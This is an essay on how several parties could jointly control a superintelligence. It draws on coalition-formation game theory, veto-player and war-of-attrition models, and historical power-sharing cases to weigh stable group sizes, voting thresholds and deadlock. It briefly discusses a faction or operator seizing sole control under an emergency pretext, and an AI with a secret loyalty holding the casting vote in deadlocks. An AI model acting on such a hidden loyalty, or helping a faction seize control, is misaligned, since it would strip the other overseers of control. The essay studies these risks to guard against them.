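A faction that expels its partners still has to share power among its own members. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas, small groups that rule together, tend to shrink until one man rules alone. On this argument, a majority that can expel the rest and take their share will do so, and then a majority of those who remain can do the same.

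In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) found instead that some groups of three or more last in their model, although nothing holds members to their promises. Members look ahead, and one who expects to be the next victim refuses to join a purge. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* is the published version of the argument, from 2008, and a short article by the same three economists applied it to juntas the next year.

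### Why three can be safer than two

Each co-controller has a power weight, a number for how much it would count in a struggle over the system. The number might reflect computers, engineers, soldiers or formal votes. Any subgroup with more than half of the current group's total weight can expel everyone else without losing anything. Those it expels get nothing and never return. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide the prize in proportion to their weights.

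A ruling coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup both can and wants to expel the rest. In the model, this means that the coalition contains no smaller group that is both winning and self-enforcing. The definition is recursive. A single ruler is always self-enforcing, so one can work out which pairs are self-enforcing, then which trios, and so on.

Pairs of co-controllers almost never hold together. If A has weight 3 and B has weight 4, B has more than half of the total weight and expels A. Only an exact tie would prevent this.

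If C joins with weight 5, nobody has more than half of the total of 12, so nobody can act alone, but any two members can expel the third. If B proposes to A that they expel C, A will refuse, because B would then be stronger than A and would expel A too. A and B each refuse to join C for the same reason. Since no two members will act together, all three stay, and A, B and C get 25, 33 and 42 per cent of the prize.

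The outcome changes if D joins with weight 10. A, B and C have a combined weight of 12, which is enough to expel D, and they know that the three of them will be safe afterwards. Expelling D raises A's share from 14 to 25 per cent and the other two shares in the same proportion. Although D is the strongest member, it cannot save itself by offering two of the others a better deal, because it outweighs any two of them combined and would soon rule alone.

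A fifth member, E, with weight 20, would make D safe. The other four have a combined weight of 22 and could expel E, but A, B and C would then expel D, so D refuses to help. Nobody can safely join E in a smaller group either, because E outweighs any three of the others combined. All five stay until E dies, and then D is in danger again. Egorov and Sonin (2026) use these numbers in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* to describe Stalin's succession, with Stalin as E and Beria as D.

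Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, draw the general lesson that an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable. A charter rule that makes small groups safer for their members can therefore make the original group less safe.

### Which sizes are stable

Suppose the members are nearly equal in power. A group of three is stable, for the same reason as the group with powers 3, 4 and 5. A group of four is not, because any three members can expel the fourth and then feel safe. Groups of five and six are also unstable, because the three strongest members have more power than the rest combined and can expel them. A group of seven is stable, because three members are too few to expel the others, and any four, five or six who did so would not be safe from one another. The next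 stable size is 15, and each stable size is twice the previous one plus one.

The sequence of stable sizes is different if members have exactly equal votes and nothing else counts. Neither member of a pair can expel the other, so a pair is stable. Any two members of a trio can therefore expel the third without fear of being expelled next. Egorov and Sonin show that the stable sizes in this case are powers of two. The same reasoning under a two-thirds rule gives a third sequence.

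| Members' power | Share of power needed to expel | Stable group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | More than half | 1, 3, 7, 15 |
| Exactly equal | More than half | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Nearly equal | More than two-thirds | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17 |

Whether three co-controllers with one vote each are stable depends on what would happen if only two were left. If those two would be deadlocked, they can expel the third and accept the deadlock. If one of them could break the deadlock by force, the weaker one has a reason to keep the third.

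"Nearly equal" also becomes a stricter condition as groups grow. Under majority rule, a group of three is stable if the strongest member has less than twice the weight of the weakest. A group of seven is stable if the strongest has less than a third more weight than the weakest, and a group of 15 if the strongest has less than a seventh more. In a group of 15, one new data centre could upset the balance.

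Under majority rule, a self-enforcing group always stops being self-enforcing when it gains or loses one member. If it gains one, either the newcomer outweighs all the others together and expels them, or the old group can expel the newcomer and be as safe as before. If it loses one, the remaining members are not safe from each other. If they had been safe without that member, one side would already have had the power and the motive to expel the other. For example, if A, B and C have power 3, 4 and 5 and C leaves, B outweighs A and takes sole control. A death, a resignation or a state's withdrawal from a consortium could therefore set off a purge among partners who had no quarrel before.

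Sometimes an existing member is expelled instead of the newcomer. Suppose a member with weight 4.5 joins A, B and C, whose weights are 3, 4 and 5. Any three of the four could expel the fourth and then be stable. A and B do best in the trio with the least total weight, because their own weights then make up a larger share of the total. They would therefore keep the newcomer and expel C. C would have good reason to vote against admitting a partner slightly weaker than itself.

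Outsiders also limit how many co-controllers can hold together. In Egorov and Sonin's model of an oligarchy, N politicians draw lots for an office that brings a material gain R and a personal satisfaction B. Any of them can call an open election instead, but the candidates would then have to promise all of R to the voters, and the winner would keep only B. The politicians prefer the lottery if (R + B)/N is greater than B, so N must be below 1 + R/B. If R is ten times B, N must be below 11, and the largest stable size is eight. A co-controller whose share has become too small might similarly do better by appealing to parliament or the public.

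The evidence for these exact sizes is thin. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin predicted that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. Egorov and Sonin cite findings that African ruling coalitions are fairly large and represent ethnic groups proportionally. They also cite Newson and Trebbi (2018), who reject the view that contests for power are winner-take-all. These findings fit the claim that several factions can coexist without a dominant leader, but they do not show whether fear of the next purge keeps the factions together, or whether groups of three outlast groups of four.

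### When a higher threshold shrinks the group

Requiring more than a simple majority to expel a partner can make some partners less safe. Suppose A, B and C have weights 3, 4 and 5. Under a simple majority rule, B and C could expel A, but C would then have 56 per cent of the remaining weight and could expel B, so B has reason not to join the plot. If expulsion instead needs more than two-thirds of the total weight, B and C can still expel A with their 75 per cent, but C can't expel B afterwards. B can then join the plot safely, and the ruling group shrinks from three to two. B and C lack the weight to expel A only if the threshold is at least 75 per cent.

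A fixed number of keys can have the same effect. Suppose eight partners hold one key each and any five can authorise an expulsion. If five partners expel the other three and the rule still requires five keys, each of the five can veto any further expulsion, so the fear of being expelled next doesn't deter them. If the rule instead required a majority of whoever remained, four of the five could expel the fifth, and some of them might hesitate to expel the first three.

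So the drafters need to test a threshold on every group that could remain after an expulsion. Very high thresholds avoid the problem, but they also let more members block ordinary decisions.

### Members who do not look ahead

The 2009 article on juntas accepts Tullock's conclusion for members who care only about the present. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, a short-sighted A helps B expel C because this would raise A's share from 25 to 43 per cent. B then expels A.

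How patient A must be to stay loyal depends on how soon B could turn on it. If A would enjoy its larger share for one period and then get nothing, the plot is worth 3/7 of a period's prize. Staying loyal is worth a quarter of the prize every period, or 0.25/(1 − δ) in total, with the same discount factor δ as before. A therefore stays loyal if δ is above about 0.42. But if B needed nine periods before it could act, A would join the plot even with δ = 0.9. A long delay between expulsions gives the partners time to react to a coup, but it also makes the first betrayal more attractive to a weak member.

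*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* tested how far real people look ahead. Students in groups of three received power weights of 20, 35 and 45 and competed for a pot of $5. A randomly chosen player proposed which players should stay, and the others voted. If the proposed group won, the game continued among its members. As with 3, 4 and 5, any two players could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then take everything, so players who looked ahead would keep all three.

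Most pairs that formed ended in sole rule, with the stronger partner taking the whole pot in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on who proposed the pair and who was in it. The weakest player earned 64 cents on average after proposing that all three share, compared with 42 cents after proposing a pair with the middle player and 12 cents after proposing one with the strongest. Weak players learned from this, and the share of their proposals that kept all three rose from 41 per cent in early games to 76 per cent in later ones.

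The other players had less reason to be careful. Middle players, who had weight 35, proposed a pair 80 per cent of the time, usually with the weakest player, who accepted 39 per cent of those offers. These offers still earned the middle player $2.84 on average, compared with $1.80 for proposing that all three share. Even in later games, the weakest player accepted one such offer in three. When someone proposed keeping all three, all three ended up sharing the pot only about half the time.

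So the group's survival depended on the foresight of its weakest member, and the stronger members profited from testing that foresight. Heads of government would have more time and better advice than students playing for $5. Players were also more likely to propose the full group in a final game with a $50 pot, but by then they had also had the most practice. Partners in a superintelligence would not get practice games in which to learn that the stronger plotter usually wins.

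### When one member keeps growing

Fixed weights are the least realistic assumption so far. Suppose C runs the system day to day and its weight grows by one each period, while A and B stay at 3 and 4. The group remains stable when C reaches 6, and also at 7, because C then only ties A and B combined. At 8, C outweighs the two together and can rule alone.

A and B can foresee this, and they could expel C while its weight is 5 or 6, since they have a majority until it reaches 7. B would gain a great deal from this but needs A's help, and A will be expelled either way, by B if it plots against C or by C if it waits. Assume that only one expulsion can take place in each period and that C's weight is now 6. Plotting gives A 3/7 of one period's prize, or about 0.43. Waiting gives it 3/13 now and 3/14 in the next period, which is worth about 0.42 with δ = 0.9. A small advance payment from B or C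 could therefore decide what A does.

Egorov and Sonin describe a less drastic remedy than expulsion. A faction grows only while one of its own people is the leader, and a majority can change the leader, though each change causes a small loss. When C reaches 7, A and B take the leadership from C and give it to A, the weakest faction. C stays in the group and keeps the weight it has gained, so it has less reason to fight than if they expelled it. The weights become 4, 4 and 7, and A can grow for several periods before the others have to replace it. Choosing the weakest faction makes these changes as rare as possible.

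When C reaches 7, A and B have exactly half of the total, so a charter that requires more than half would force them to act one period earlier than in the example. Egorov and Sonin use the model to explain how Mexico's long-ruling party and, after Mao's death, China's Communist Party replaced their leaders regularly. They note that China has since abolished term limits for its leader.

For co-controllers, the remedy works only if C's strength comes from its post. Rotating the administrator's job would slow a partner that gains strength from running the system, but not one that owns the factories that make the next chips. The remedy also requires C's strength to grow gradually. If one new version of the system raised C's weight from 5 to 8, A and B couldn't watch C approach the limit and would have to act on a forecast, as the declining side does in a preventive war.

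### How well the assumptions fit an AI system

The model adds partners' weights together, but the parts of control over an AI system cannot always be added this way. A company with the only copy of the AI system and a state with the only suitable computers need each other, so their partnership could last even though it has only two members. By contrast, an administrator who can lock everyone else out in a minute has more power than any number of partners with votes. Weights are a reasonable guide only when each partner has some of each resource, such as its own computers, staff and access.

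Whether a group holds together also depends on who captures an expelled partner's strength. Egorov and Sonin assume that the remaining members receive it in proportion to their own, which leaves the balance among them unchanged. Suppose A, B and C expel D, but D's data centres are on C's territory. If C captures more than six of D's ten units, it outweighs A and B and can expel them. A and B would then be safer keeping D. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a dissertation, examines groups in which a member's power changes with its share of resources. It finds that self-enforcement can fail in some of these cases unless power or the set of possible coalitions is restricted.

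In the basic model, expulsion does no damage. If it permanently destroys part of the prize, the remaining members gain only when the expelled member's share is larger than the part destroyed. They gain from expelling D from the group of four unless doing so destroys more than 45 per cent of the prize. A newcomer with weight 1 who joins A, B and C has a share of about 8 per cent, so a loss of 10 per cent is enough to protect it. Such losses therefore protect small partners best, but that protection would disappear if the AI could carry out an expulsion without damaging anything.

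The assumption that everyone knows the weights matters because the weaker plotter stays loyal only if it knows that it is the weaker one. For example, three partners of nearly equal strength might each get about a third of the prize, with none of them knowing who is strongest. If two of them expel the third and then fight, each has an even chance of getting everything, which is worth half of the prize on average. Partners who value resources in proportion to their amount would take that gamble unless the fight destroyed more than a third of the prize. Plotters in a group with exactly equal votes face the same uncertainty, because they can't tell from the votes which of them will be next. Hidden copies and secret loyalties would make such uncertainty normal in a shared AI project.

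Partners whose wants can be satisfied would refuse a 50% chance of everything, so uncertainty about who would come next deters them almost as well as certainty would.

Long horizons are more plausible for a state than for the people who act for it. An official with a 40 per cent chance of still being in post next period has an effective δ of at most 0.4. In A's position, that official would join B's plot, even if the plot would be a disaster for the state.

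The patience that keeps a group together can also lead it to refuse new members, even when admitting them would at first benefit everyone. Acemoglu and his co-authors found in 2012 that groups may resist useful changes because of the further changes these would make possible. Suppose the present co-controllers get 10 per period from the system. Admitting a partner with better chips would raise this to 12 for one period, but the newcomer could then rewrite the rules and leave them with 6 per period from then on. With δ = 0.9, admitting the partner is worth 12 + 54 = 66 to them, while keeping it out is worth 100. They would admit it only if δ were below one third.

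## Deadlock and the choice of voting rule

Co-controllers who do not want to expel each other may still fail to agree on what the system should do. Deadlock occurs when they cannot reach a decision because every option has enough opponents to block it. The voting rule largely determines how often this happens, but a rule that makes deadlock rare also makes it easier for a faction to take over.

### How many keys an order should need

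Threshold authorisation requires at least k of n key holders to approve an action. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to build such a rule into a cryptographic key, using the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has the full signing key, any one of them can misuse it. If all of them have to sign every cheque, the company is safe but can hardly pay its bills. If any three can sign, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

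If an order needs approval from k of the n co-controllers, any k who collude can order whatever they like, including the removal of the others. Any n − k + 1 can block an order by refusing, because fewer than k are then left to approve it. Raising k by one therefore means that a plot needs one more person, but one fewer can cause a deadlock.

Suppose there are five holders. Each independently joins a plot with probability 0.1 and, separately, refuses a needed action with probability 0.1. Under unanimity, a plot succeeds only if all five join, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But a needed action goes ahead only if all five agree, which has a probability of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so they block it in 41 per cent of cases. If three approvals are enough, a plot succeeds with probability

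10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five holders join. Blocking also takes three holders, so its probability is the same.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Plot succeeds | Needed action blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three of five is the natural choice for a group that fears a blocked action and a successful plot equally. Requiring four approvals instead of three raises the chance of a blocked action by nine times as much as it lowers the chance of a successful plot, so the change is worthwhile if a successful plot would be more than nine times as bad as a blocked action. Moving from four to five is worthwhile if it would be more than 729 times as bad. If needed actions come up a hundred times as often as chances to plot, these figures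 rise to 900 and 72,900. Permanent loss of control might well be that much worse than a month's delay, so unanimity could make sense for rare decisions, such as changing who may command the system, even if it would cripple daily work.

If holders decide independently, adding more of them seems to reduce both dangers. With eleven holders and a threshold of six, each failure has a probability of about 0.03 per cent. But independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose three of the five holders are companies that always do what the same government tells them, and the government joins a plot with probability 0.1. Under a three-of-five rule, each failure then has a probability of 10 per cent. Under unanimity, a plot needs only the government and the two remaining holders, so it succeeds once in 1,000 cases instead of once in 100,000.

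Holders may also make the same choice at the same time without having agreed to. Suppose that in one case out of ten a crisis frightens everyone, and each holder then joins a plot with probability 0.55. In the other nine cases the probability is 0.05, so the average is still 0.1. A plot now succeeds in about 6 per cent of cases if it needs three of the five holders, and in about 0.5 per cent if it needs all five. Co-controllers who all take advice from the same AI would be especially likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Plotters also approach the most willing partners first, rather than recruiting at random.

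### Who has to agree, and how far apart they are

The arithmetic treats a refusal as an accident, but partners usually refuse because they want something else. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their aims, the fewer changes they will all accept.

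Suppose the partners have to decide what share of the computers to use for defence, which is now 20 per cent. A wants 30 per cent, B 50 and C 80, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. If only B and C have vetoes, neither would block a change to any share between 20 and 80 per cent, because both prefer that to the present share. If A also has a veto, the range shrinks to between 20 and 40. If a fourth partner who wants 10 per cent has a veto too, no change is possible.

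Removing B's veto changes nothing if A and C keep theirs, because B accepts every change that both of them accept. Tsebelis says that A and C "absorb" B. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to the risk of deadlock. A dozen partners with similar aims may decide more easily than two with opposed ones.

The partner who drafts the proposals also has an advantage. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, A proposes 30 per cent, and if C can, C proposes just under 40. Among co-controllers, the drafter might be the AI or whichever partner instructs it.

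Absences can raise the share of votes needed among those present. Tsebelis points out that when a third of a parliament's members are absent, a rule that requires a majority of all members in effect requires three-quarters of those present. If two of five key holders are out of reach or boycott the vote, a three-of-five rule requires all three remaining holders to agree. With the same probability of refusal as before, the chance that an action is blocked rises from 0.9 per cent to 27 per cent.

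Tsebelis's main example of a rule change is the European Community. Its governments in practice required unanimity in their Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. The new rule probably explains only part of this, since governments that give up their vetoes are likely to want more legislation anyway.

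### Waiting for the other side to give in

Partners can remain deadlocked even when they all know some agreement would be better than none. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, use a war of attrition to explain why governments let debt and inflation grow for years when everyone can see that the policy has to end. Each group agrees that somebody must pay higher taxes but waits for another group to accept the larger share.

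The same could happen if two co-controllers agreed that the system needed a costly repair. Suppose the one that gives in pays for most of it and ends up with 4, while the other gets 6. Each loses 0.1 for every month they wait. A co-controller that waits another month gains 2 if the other gives in, so it keeps waiting as long as it thinks the chance of that is above 5 per cent. If the split were 3 and 7, any chance above 2.5 per cent would be enough. Alesina and Drazen similarly find that delays are longer when the burden is divided more unequally.

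The delay depends on hidden information. Each side knows how much waiting hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. A side that knew it would give in first would gain nothing by holding out. As the months pass, each learns that the other is not the type to give in early, until one decides that it is no longer worth waiting.

Alesina and Drazen also find that countries wait longer when they have adapted to the damage. If each co-controller built a smaller system of its own to use during disputes, the disputes would hurt less and probably last longer.

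After the First World War, France, Germany and Italy all went through such a stalemate. The programme that stabilised French finances in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924. In the episodes Alesina and Drazen describe, agreement came when one side had become politically dominant, and the weaker groups often bore more of the cost. They caution that no single model explains every case. The pattern is worrying for co-controllers because, if one partner becomes dominant enough to end a deadlock, shared control may end too.

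### What the system does in the meantime

When a parliament deadlocks, the existing laws stay in force. The partners in a superintelligence would have to choose what happens when they cannot agree. Assuming that the AI obeys whoever validly commands it does not determine what it should do in a deadlock, because nobody has given it a valid new command.

**If the system stops**, the advantage goes to whoever needs it least, such as a partner with another AI system or a rival outside the group. Suppose an agreement would produce 20 a month for A and B together. If the system stops, A still gets 6 from a smaller system of its own, and B gets 1. If they agree and split the remaining 13 equally, A gets 12.5 and B gets 7.5. Stopping could also do irreversible harm if hospitals or power grids depended on the system.

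**If it continues with its last instructions**, whoever benefits from those instructions has the advantage. Suppose they give A 5 and B 13. A new agreement would then add only 2, and splitting that equally would give A 6 and B 14. The choice of default has cut A's share by more than half without changing any votes. This default also rewards a faction that gets an instruction approved while the others aren't paying attention. If every order needs four of five approvals, including an order to repeal, two holders can keep the old instruction in force indefinitely. The partners could let instructions expire unless renewed, but then a deadlock over renewal would stop the system.

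If the AI acts on its own judgement when the partners deadlock, it has the casting vote in every dispute. That favours the partner whose aims the AI's training best reflects. A secret loyalty in the AI would do the most damage under this arrangement. A partner who expected the AI to side with them would also have a reason to cause deadlocks.

Partners could combine these defaults, for example by letting the system keep power grids running but stop all weapons research. They would then need to agree in advance which default applies to each task.

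Tsebelis argues that when a political system cannot change policy, the government or the whole regime may fall, or judges and officials may start making policy themselves. In an AI project, the engineers who run the system day to day would be best placed to make policy in this way.

### Four powers in Germany

The Allied Control Council shows what can happen when each partner goes its own way if they fail to agree. In June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took joint authority over defeated Germany. Their military commanders had to decide unanimously on matters affecting the whole country, but each had supreme authority in his own zone.

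The council agreed on some things, such as repealing Nazi laws and, in 1947, formally abolishing the state of Prussia. But France blocked the central German departments that the other three had planned, and the powers could not agree on reparations or a common economic policy. Each commander therefore kept governing his own zone, and the zones diverged. In early 1948 the three Western powers met in London with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to prepare a government for western Germany. They did not invite the Soviet Union, whose representative walked out of the council on 20 March. The council then stopped governing, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states.

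The unanimity rule was hardly the only cause, given how hostile the powers had become. A majority rule would not have held them together either, because the Soviet Union would have expected to lose three to one and, with an army in its zone, could have ignored the result. All four had territory and troops, so they could separate without one of them taking everything. Co-controllers might separate similarly if each had a working copy of the system. If the only copy ran in one partner's data centre, separating would leave that partner in sole control.

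### When an emergency makes a veto look intolerable

An emergency makes waiting more dangerous and gives a faction a reason to act without the others. Suppose the system detects an attack on its data centres, and the partner that operates it asks for wider powers to respond. Four of the five partners must approve, and two refuse. If the operator goes ahead anyway, its staff may obey because the order seems necessary, and the other partners may not learn in time whether the danger was real. A faction could also create such a situation deliberately, by exaggerating the threat or having an ally cast the blocking vote.

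A pretext also reduces the penalty for failure. If the party with proportional values and a third of the prize could claim to have acted in good faith, and so keep a quarter of the prize after a failed seizure, the chance of success it needs would fall from one third to 11 per cent.

Emergency powers can break a deadlock. Alesina and Drazen note that Germany ended its hyperinflation in November 1923 after an Enabling Act let the government pass fiscal measures by decree, bypassing a deadlocked legislature. Ten years later, another Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and the cabinet never gave that power back. Partners who give one member temporary emergency control of a superintelligence would have to take it back from someone who might by then be stronger than all of them.

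### The veto in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch famously argued that a veto is too slow for a dangerous technology. Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. The UN Charter allowed penalties only if all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that no veto should protect states that broke the agreement, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

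The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and keep the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain why neither plan suited the other side. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm early. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the first stages and could abandon the process without losing much, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". A party that makes its concessions after the others can therefore have a veto that isn't in the voting rules.

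Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. In December, ten members of the commission voted to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan still went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

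The formal veto probably mattered less than the attention it received would suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* similarly objected that a state willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment. The proposals themselves left another way to respond. A passage in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* states that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that mistrust and conflicting interests would have caused the negotiations to fail anyway.

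During this deadlock, both countries continued their atomic programmes by default. That favoured the United States, the only nuclear power until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### In defence of deadlock

Whether deadlock is harmful depends on what it prevents. Tsebelis says that people who like the status quo should like institutions that make it hard to change, and he is surprised at how often others overlook this.

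Partners have a further reason to accept delay before an irreversible act, because they may learn in the meantime whether it is safe. Suppose they are considering a step with a 95% chance of a gain of 10 and a 5% chance of a loss of 100. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. If a delay causes a loss of 1 but lets them learn which outcome to expect, they can act only when it is safe, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average. They should wait, even though acting at once would be better than never acting. The argument fails if the delay causes a loss of more than 5, or if the partners learn nothing from it.

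A high threshold also reduces the risk from honest mistakes. If each of five holders has a 0.1 probability of wrongly approving a disastrous order, the same calculation used for plots gives the probability that enough of them approve it for it to pass. The same caveat applies, since their mistakes may not be independent.

Vetoes can also make promises more credible. Tsebelis notes that economists often value a political system that cannot easily change its rules, because people can then rely on them. Similarly, a co-controller has less reason to launch a preventive attack if nobody can change its rights without its consent. This is a stronger reason to allow vetoes on charter changes than on daily operations, where delay does more harm and the partners can more easily correct a mistake.

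But a veto restrains only partners who need the others' permission. If one partner has its own copy of the weights, or can operate the system without the others' keys, a deadlock delays everyone else while that partner keeps using it.

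## What happened when small groups shared power

Dictatorships provide the best large body of evidence on how small groups share power and use votes and vetoes when no court has authority over them. However, all of this evidence comes from rulers who depended on soldiers, officials and workers.

### Who removes dictators

Svolik collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

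| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

An insider is anyone from the leader's inner circle, the government, or the army and police. Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. The 205 therefore include both Khrushchev, whose party colleagues replaced him in 1964, and Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah, whom officers overthrew in 1966. Coups remain the most common cause even when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

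Dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. But these figures don't show how long shared rule usually lasts, because they count only leaders who fell, not those who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. They also count a coup against a junta's leader the same whether it came after 30 days or 30 years. Calculating a survival rate would require a list of all the groups that shared power, including those that never had a coup.

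The count also mixes opposite events. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him after he stopped listening to them, and then went on ruling together. A general who expels the rest of his junta ends shared rule, but both events might be counted as removals by insiders. It omits the most complete failures of shared rule. Stalin, for example, started as one of several leaders and destroyed the others, but he isn't among the 316 because he died of a stroke.

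A group can also outlast its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. In the rest, the same regime continued under a new leader. This figure doesn't measure whether the surviving members still shared power.

### How often one leader takes over

Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when the leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and neither the army nor the ruling party can restrain him. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), these regimes made up 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 and 40 per cent in 2010.

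The personalist share of autocracies could have risen without any collective regime collapsing into one-man rule, so the increase does not measure how often such collapses happen. Suppose 23 of 100 autocracies are personalist, and 42 of the other 77 become democracies. The personalist share of the remaining 58 is then about 40 per cent, although no new personalist regime has appeared. Many communist one-party states did disappear in those years.

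Data on individual leaders are more useful. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use eight indicators that Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled for 1946 to 2010. Each records a step a dictator might take to free himself from his colleagues, such as appointing people personally loyal to him, reducing the party's executive committee to a rubber stamp, taking personal control of the security services or founding a private guard.

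Four in five dictators (373 of 466) took at least one of these steps. The 93 who took none included Leonid Brezhnev of the Soviet Union, who ruled for 18 years, and Sangoulé Lamizana of Burkina Faso, who ruled for 14. The other 91 ruled for 2.7 years on average, compared with almost nine years for all dictators.

The four-in-five figure counts even a single round of loyal appointments as a step, though the others may still be quite able to remove the leader afterward. It therefore doesn't measure how often groups lose power to one man. The short tenures also don't prove that restraint causes leaders to fall, because a leader who falls after a year has had little time to grab power.

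In dealing with the military, 139 leaders began only by promoting loyal officers, and 84 per cent of them did so in their first year. Only seven began with a purge alone, and they lasted less than four years on average. Another 29 purged as a second step, typically about six years after the first, and they lasted 16 years on average. Leaders who stay in power longer have more time to take a second step, so waiting to purge may not be why they lasted. Still, partners who watch only for an open attack would usually miss the first step, which in an AI project might be one partner's choice of the engineers who administer the system.

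Some groups resist a leader better than others. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) note in *Power Concentration* that members of an inner circle all want the regime to survive but compete with each other for power. If they are divided, the leader can bargain with each separately. Suppose he needs the support of any three of five factions. Together, the five might demand half of the spoils, or 10 per cent each. If he approaches them one at a time, each fears being one of the two left out and may settle for 2 per cent. He then gives up 6 per cent of the spoils instead of 50.

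Whether a leader has to share power also depends on how strong the leader is on taking office. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) reviews work by Meng that treats rulers as most vulnerable early on. Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, took office without broad support, so he had to share power to avoid a coup. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had led a mass independence movement, and his colleagues could not credibly threaten him. The co-controllers of an AI system might likewise have the most influence over its operator before the system is finished.

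It is unclear whether a regime becomes more fragile when one man takes it over. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Ruling Society*, found that personalisation makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner.

### Deals after civil wars

Peace agreements often give former enemies a share of the government. Meng and colleagues count this as power-sharing only if the deal both divides the benefits of office and gives the ruler something to lose if he breaks his word. If a former rebel gets a ministry, a salary and a car, but the president can dismiss him at will, the president has only bought him off.

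Any average for how long power-sharing lasts is therefore hard to interpret, because a list of peace deals that award cabinet seats will include both real sharing and purchases of this kind. Meng and colleagues say that in democracies, ethnic quotas, federalism and similar institutions have a mixed record at best in preventing renewed conflict.

Either institutions or weapons can deter parties from breaking a deal. Weak institutions do little, because a ruler who can ignore the legislature gives up no power by promising seats in it. Weapons protect their holder, but they also let him attack. The Kurds in northern Iraq kept their own militia, the Peshmerga, which made it risky for Baghdad to go back on its promises of autonomy. When the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the same militia helped the region become almost independent.

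South Sudan's 2015 peace deal shows how quickly armed partners can clash. The rebel leader Riek Machar returned to the capital as vice-president in April 2016 with more than a thousand of his own soldiers. That July they fought the president's troops in the city, and Machar fled. Bosnia's power-sharing arrangement has lasted since 1995, but with outside enforcement. NATO initially sent about 60,000 troops, and a foreign official, the High Representative, gained the power to impose laws and dismiss elected politicians. If the parties sharing control of a superintelligence became stronger than every outside power, no outsider could enforce their agreement this way, and their situation would be closer to South Sudan's.

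Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives shared power without foreign troops. Under their 1957 agreement, they divided public offices equally and alternated the presidency from 1958 to 1974. Each president left when his term ended. Four years in the presidency evidently gave neither party a decisive advantage. The two parties also shut everyone else out of power, and guerrilla movements grew during those years.

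Allies who fought a long war together may share power better than enemies who made peace. Meng and Paine observe in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are typically very durable. Rebel leaders have to delegate to their commanders to win, so by the time they take power, each side has years of evidence that the other keeps its promises. Founders who have built an AI system together might have some of this trust, but states that merge rival projects would not.

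### A third partner who lost his army

In November 43 BC, a law gave supreme power over Rome for five years to Mark Antony, Lepidus and Julius Caesar's heir, Octavian. They formed this alliance, the Second Triumvirate, because Caesar's assassins had raised an army in the eastern provinces and none of the three could be confident of defeating them alone.

Antony and Octavian beat the assassins at Philippi the next year. They then needed Lepidus much less, and left him little more than the province of Africa. In 37 BC, Antony and Octavian renewed their bargain. Antony handed over about 120 warships at once in exchange for a promise of some 20,000 soldiers, most of whom Octavian never sent.

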